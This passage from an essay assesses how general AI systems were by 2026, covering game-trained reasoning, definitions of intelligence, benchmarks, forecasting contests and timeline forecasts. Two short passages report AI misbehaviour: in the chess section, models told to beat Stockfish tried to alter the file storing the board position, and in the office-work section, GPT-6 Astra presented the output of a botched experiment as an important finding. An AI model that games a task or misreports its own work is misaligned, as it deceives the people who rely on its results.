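| DeepSeek-distilled 7B, trained to reason | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Ten points is a large gain from noughts and crosses. Liu and colleagues used another language model to look for reasoning patterns common to the games and the mathematics. Late in training, the smaller Qwen model worked through separate cases in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because fewer mathematics problems involve a gamble.

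The training could also go wrong. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against an opponent that moved at random. When it trained against a fixed opponent, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but it improved less on the reasoning tests, apparently because it had learned to exploit that opponent. The two seats in a game aren't equally good, so the researchers compared each result with the average for that game and seat. Without this adjustment, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

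I'd be wrong to call the gain a measure of how much mathematics is hidden in poker, and the table suggests another explanation.

The models that had only been pretrained gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the one that had already practised reasoning gained 1.4. Training on poker alone raised the smaller Qwen model's score to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from learning to reason carefully in writing before answering, which models could learn from many kinds of practice.

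Research on a different kind of self-play suggests the same conclusion. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared a small model before and after it trained on coding problems it set for itself. When both versions had many attempts at each problem, the trained model was still "bounded by the base model". Practice can raise a model's usual score a great deal without making any new problem solvable, because a model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts already has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

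Other experiments have found transfer. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights only on logic puzzles after pretraining, and the model improved on hard mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its reasoning less varied, but adding a bonus for unusual steps raised the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts by a further 7 percentage points. In *GlyphBench* (2026), Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues trained a small model on 100 games drawn in text characters. It then scored 63.48% on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated problems, and beat copies trained on mathematics or code. Some of those problems are puzzles and games, so the training and test tasks were more alike than poker and algebra.

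How a model learns from a game seems to matter as much as the choice of game. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), training a model on the video game Snake by reinforcement learning improved its mathematics, especially with expressions and coordinates. Training it to imitate examples of Snake instead lowered its results by 9.7% in mathematics and 12.7% in geometry. Reinforcement learning may still teach the wrong thing, because a win earns the same reward whether the model reasoned carefully or used a trick that works only in that game. *Stratagem* (2026) tries to fix this with an extra reward for reasoning that looks abstract enough to use elsewhere, and reports substantial gains in mathematics and coding.

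These results are good evidence that skill at a game can sometimes help with other tasks. But they do little to show that games alone could have produced a general system, because every model had learned to read, write and do some mathematics before it played any games.

### When a machine succeeds, was the task ever intelligent?

AI researchers have long complained that people stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Davies (2006), in *Happy Deep Blue Day*, repeats their joke that AI stands for "Almost Implemented". Tan had made much the same point about Deep Blue. Even a critical essay in The American Scholar notes that supposed breakthroughs are "regularly demoted to plain old applications when their novelty wears off".

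The complaint is fair when a critic changes the standard every time a machine meets it. But a critic can reply that the first judgement was mistaken. People assumed that chess needed general intelligence because the people who play it well have plenty of other abilities. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored and want to discuss poetry instead. Deep Blue could beat the world champion but couldn't discuss poetry. The sensible conclusion was that chess doesn't require general intelligence, and AI researchers had to change their minds as much as anyone.

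That reply is more convincing from someone who said beforehand what would count, as Dreyfus did. In 1965 he put natural language and guessing riddles among the activities where digital computers "necessarily have the least success", so he couldn't consistently have said later that they never required much. Bergstrom and West took a similar risk in *The First-Step Fallacy* when they mocked the optimists' line that language models "can't do math yet, but they will only get better". The optimists' argument was bad, since improvement so far doesn't guarantee more of it, but they were right that the models would get better at math.

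## How general are the AI systems of 2026?

Language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but a program could do that and nothing else. Measuring how general a system is requires deciding which tasks to count and how much weight to give each.

Paul Armer, head of the computing department at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, doubted that one scale was enough to measure intelligence. In *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (1960), he proposed treating intelligence as having many dimensions. A machine could then be far ahead of people on some dimensions, as computers already were at arithmetic, and far behind on others, as they were at conversation. Most people who have since tried to define machine intelligence have wanted a single number.

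### Two definitions

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that didn't use human beings as the standard. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, added up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which receives observations and chooses actions |
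| μ | An environment, such as a maze or a card game, which responds to the actions and gives rewards |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer could simulate |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1 |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

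Each extra bit in the program halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. If there were only two environments, a guessing game of 10 bits and a card game of 13 bits, the guessing game would count eight times as much. An agent that scored 0.9 at guessing and 0.1 at cards would be more than four times as intelligent as one with the scores reversed.

This explains why a chess program gets almost no credit. If the shortest program for a game of chess takes 1,000 bits, playing perfectly adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the total, a number with 301 zeros after the decimal point. Medicine, law and nearly everything else people want machines to do also get almost no credit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, as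 a reason for these weights. That objection seems right if the aim is to learn what a machine could usefully do.

No program can compute K for every environment, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents a practical test built from randomly sampled programs. Developers don't use this test to compare language models.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that adding up skill was a mistake in the first place, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill at almost anything. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task gets credit for

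difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system had before it started learning, and experience is how much it practised. The difficulty is greater the more the task differs from the practice. AlphaZero played 44 million practice games of chess. A person who becomes a strong player after a few thousand games would lose to it every time, yet could score much higher on Chollet's measure, depending on how one counts people's priors.

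The two definitions give different results for language models. Legg and Hutter ignore how a model learned, so one that has read much of the web and does well at thousands of tasks gets full credit for its performance. Chollet's formula divides that performance by the amount the model has read.

### Many tests on one scale

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 questions written by specialists in more than 100 subjects. It includes only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, so the low initial scores were partly a result of its design. The best model scored 8% in early 2025, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025). Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable could use tools, so the increase isn't entirely due to what it had learned. But programmers didn't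 have to rebuild it for each subject, as they did with expert systems.

A single exam can be unrepresentative, so Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D and a steepness a:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If D is 160 and a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 27% and one with 170 should score 73%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from published results, which lets it compare models that never took the same test. In November 2026 it adopted a new statistical method that estimates uncertainty better. That month Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best.

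One number can summarise so many tests because the scores tend to rise together. A model that beats another at mathematics will usually also beat it at law and programming. Charles Spearman found a similar pattern among schoolchildren in 1904 and took it as evidence of a general intelligence behind all their results. Language models' scores may rise together simply because each new model is larger, learns from better data and is trained more on everything its developer cares about. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also rise together, though neither depends on the other. Still, the pattern distinguishes language models from Deep Blue, since more work on Deep Blue would not have made it any better at law.

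The index also hides the kind of differences Armer had in mind. Lee separated the subjects in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software, 164 to 167.

### Forecasts and diagnoses

Forecasting is a good test of breadth because the questions can concern anything from elections to prices, and the answers can't be in the training data. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. In spring 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points per question. On questions from May to August 2026 they led by only 0.26, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The points are logarithmic, so a lead of 20 means giving about 22% more probability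 to what happened, and a lead of 0.26 means giving about 0.26% more. The programs are mostly language models that people have equipped to search for news and combine several guesses, so their builders deserve some of the credit.

Medicine is a harder test because doctors have to decide what to find out. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft, October 2026) describes a study in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. MAI-DxO organises general language models to work like a panel of doctors.

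| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The hard cases were a little unfair to the physicians, who could use reference materials but couldn't ask a specialist, as they could in a hospital. The gap was smaller but still large in the emergency cases, which are closer to the physicians' usual work. Simulated patients can't be frightened, confused or hard to examine, so the study measures only the diagnostic part of a doctor's job.

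In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, describes giving Fable tasks that nobody had prepared as tests. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, and he knew of no public instructions for doing this. Fable studied the keyboard's software, worked out how to change the colours of the keys and detect turns of the knob, and wrote six games on its first try. It also rebuilt W. H. Auden's notoriously demanding 1941 literature course as a website, with pages on all 35 major works. The first version was accurate but dull, the second was a children's game about ringing bells, and Mollick had to point out both problems.

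Mollick takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" on a computer. He calls Fable "Jagged AGI" because it falls well short of people in parts of many tasks. His examples are anecdotes, but they cover a wider range of tasks than any narrow system could manage.

### Back to chess

Chess is one of the tasks at which general models look worst. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine learning contests, held a tournament for eight general language models, which had to play without a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in all four games of the final. Kimi K2 lost in the first round because it kept proposing illegal moves. Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, guessed ratings of about 1200 for o3 and 800 for Grok, the level of casual players. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani and colleagues, 2025) tested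 more than 50 models, and many struggled to finish a game or win consistently against an opponent that moved at random.

Stockfish is rated above 3,500 on the lists for chess programs. A player rated 2,300 points lower should score about one point against it in 560,000 games. Those lists aren't calibrated against human ratings, so the exact figure means little, but o3 would have had no realistic chance against Stockfish.

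General models have since improved at chess. In February 2026 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings in Kaggle's arena, well ahead of the previous generation. Those ratings compare language models only with each other. Stockfish checks tens of millions of positions every second. A model that writes out its reasoning can examine only a tiny fraction of that number, so dedicated engines are very probably still far ahead.

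Chess is also an exception to the pattern of scores rising together. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, played at an Elo rating of about 1750 in tests by the computer scientist Mathieu Acher. Many later models played worse, even though they were better at almost everything else. The older model probably played better because it simply continued text, and its training data contained many records of games.

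A model with access to a computer can make up for its weakness at chess by downloading Stockfish, a free chess engine, and copying its moves. That would be cheating in a tournament but sensible for someone who just needed a good move. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told models to win against Stockfish on a computer they could control. Some tried to alter the file that stored the position.

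### Unfamiliar games

Chollet published his own test with his definition. Each puzzle in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but GPT-3 solved none of them. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

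The games in ARC-AGI-3 were supposed to be hard for language models, but in 2026 the models caught up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's chart did not. This difference makes the improvement look bigger than it was, but Astra still solved the games.

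The team behind ARC has cautioned that a near-perfect score isn't proof of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related problem that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. The score also leaves out half of Chollet's formula. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games could score 99.9% despite having learned much less efficiently than a person who had never seen one.

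Longer games leave more room for improvement. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report on tests with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards. In six months, the best models went from almost never winning to winning more than 90% of their games at the easiest setting. The results at the hardest setting follow.

| Game | Best model | Top human players (estimated) |
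|---|---|---|
| *Slay the Spire* | 20% | 85% |
| *Slay the Spire 2* | 35% | about 95% |

The original game is nearly ten years old, and players have written a great deal of advice about it online. Epoch added the sequel, which came out in 2026, to check whether the models were relying on that advice. The models' results held up reasonably well on the sequel, so they evidently weren't just repeating what players had written.

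None of this requires a model to get better with practice. Epoch AI tests that ability by having models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated board game, and comparing how many of 21 objectives they and people reach. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that the models learned from experience.

This is unsurprising given their design. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developer releases it, so it can apply what it learned in one game to the next only by keeping notes and using them well. Samuel's checkers program, by contrast, changed its own scoring formula as it played. By Chollet's definition, this may be the most important gap. Employers would probably agree, since they expect a new employee to need less help in the third month than in the first week.

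### A week at the office

Epoch also tested whether models could do its employees' work. It chose 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and the design of experiments. It gave each of six models its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

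Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work. Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable produced a cluttered chart even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics to follow. In general, the models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

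The standard is strict, since many human first drafts also need changes. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once a model can do them makes the remaining score understate how useful the models are. But reporting the result of a faulty set-up as a discovery is a serious mistake in research, because someone who trusted the report would have come to believe something false.

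In November 2026, Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, and none met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Models also showed poor judgement in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), which asked them to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25, so the result is weak evidence of skill. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near 50%, and Astra did worse. With only 92 pairs, the difference between slightly below chance and slightly above it may be luck, but the gap between the models and people is too large to be luck.

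### Two readings of the same year

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared that AGI had arrived when the company released GPT-6 Astra, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but doubt that test results show as much as they seem to. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that most tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that the gap between those tasks and open-ended ones is growing. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers rejected the papers "unambiguously".

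They also argue that people and organisations will limit how fast AI changes society, whatever the models can do. A program might find a promising drug in a day, but the clinical trial would still take years. This is a claim about AI's effects rather than its generality, since a drug found by a fully general machine would need the same trial.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to full generality. Less than three months earlier,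 the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of the AI researcher arriving before 2029.

Their biggest reason for the change was a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures. Anthropic's combined score on a set of tests had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose at a rate of about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. That would mean AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. If faster research leads to better AI, which speeds up research further, a superhuman researcher could arrive soon.

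The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, which would put AI's contribution anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of two and a half. METR called the 80% figure a guess, and the public version of its report omits the evidence that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

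Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Extending the recent trend in models' research ability gave a date between July and September 2027, while extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the scenarios that matched METR's figure. These methods are less independent than they look, because several start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's data about itself. Before the report came out, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. They reasonably revised the forecast, but such a surprise is also a reason to check the measurement.

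Most of the tests behind METR's figure have clear goals and checkable results. Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has improved rapidly at such tasks, so they could accept the 1.9 and still reject the forecast. The forecast depends on whether the ability to choose good questions and notice a botched experiment will improve along with the test scores. Epoch's staff tasks and *TASTE* suggest that this ability has lagged so far. But in six months models went from barely winning *Slay the Spire* to winning nearly every game at its easiest setting, so a large gap in November 2026 is weak evidence that one will remain at the end of 2027.
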